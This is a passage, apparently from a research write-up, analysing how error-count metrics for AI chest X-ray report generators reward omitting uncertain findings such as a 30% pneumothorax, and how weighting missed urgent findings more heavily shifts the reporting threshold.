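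Both judges penalized invented abnormalities. Adding three hedged abnormal statements to each report raised RadMatch's error count by 2.33 and lowered GREEN's score by 0.32. GREEN's particular weakness is therefore repetition of text already in the report.

### What an error count would reward

An error count gives no credit for matches, so a generator can't improve its score by repeating them. But it doesn't penalise repetition either, so a developer who trains a generator on an error count would still need to monitor report length.

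It also gives the generator an incentive to mention a finding only when its probability given the image, p, is above 0.5. Mentioning the finding produces 1 − p expected errors, and omitting it produces p. CRIMSON's weights don't change this threshold, because a finding of weight w adds w to the score if it is right and subtracts w if it is wrong.

A model would therefore do better under both scores by leaving out a small pneumothorax that has a 30% probability of being present. A radiologist would probably mention the possibility and suggest another image, since missing a pneumothorax is worse than checking for one unnecessarily. Hedging doesn't solve the problem in RadMatch, which marks "possible pneumothorax" as incorrect if the reference reports a definite one.

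A generator trained on such a count could learn to report only obvious findings and drift towards the normal template, which already has fewer significant errors than seven of the ten models on MIMIC-CXR. To avoid this, a developer could penalize a missed urgent finding more than a false one. If the penalty were three times as large, mentioning the finding would give the lower expected penalty whenever its probability p of being present was above 0.25, since 3p is then greater than 1 − p.
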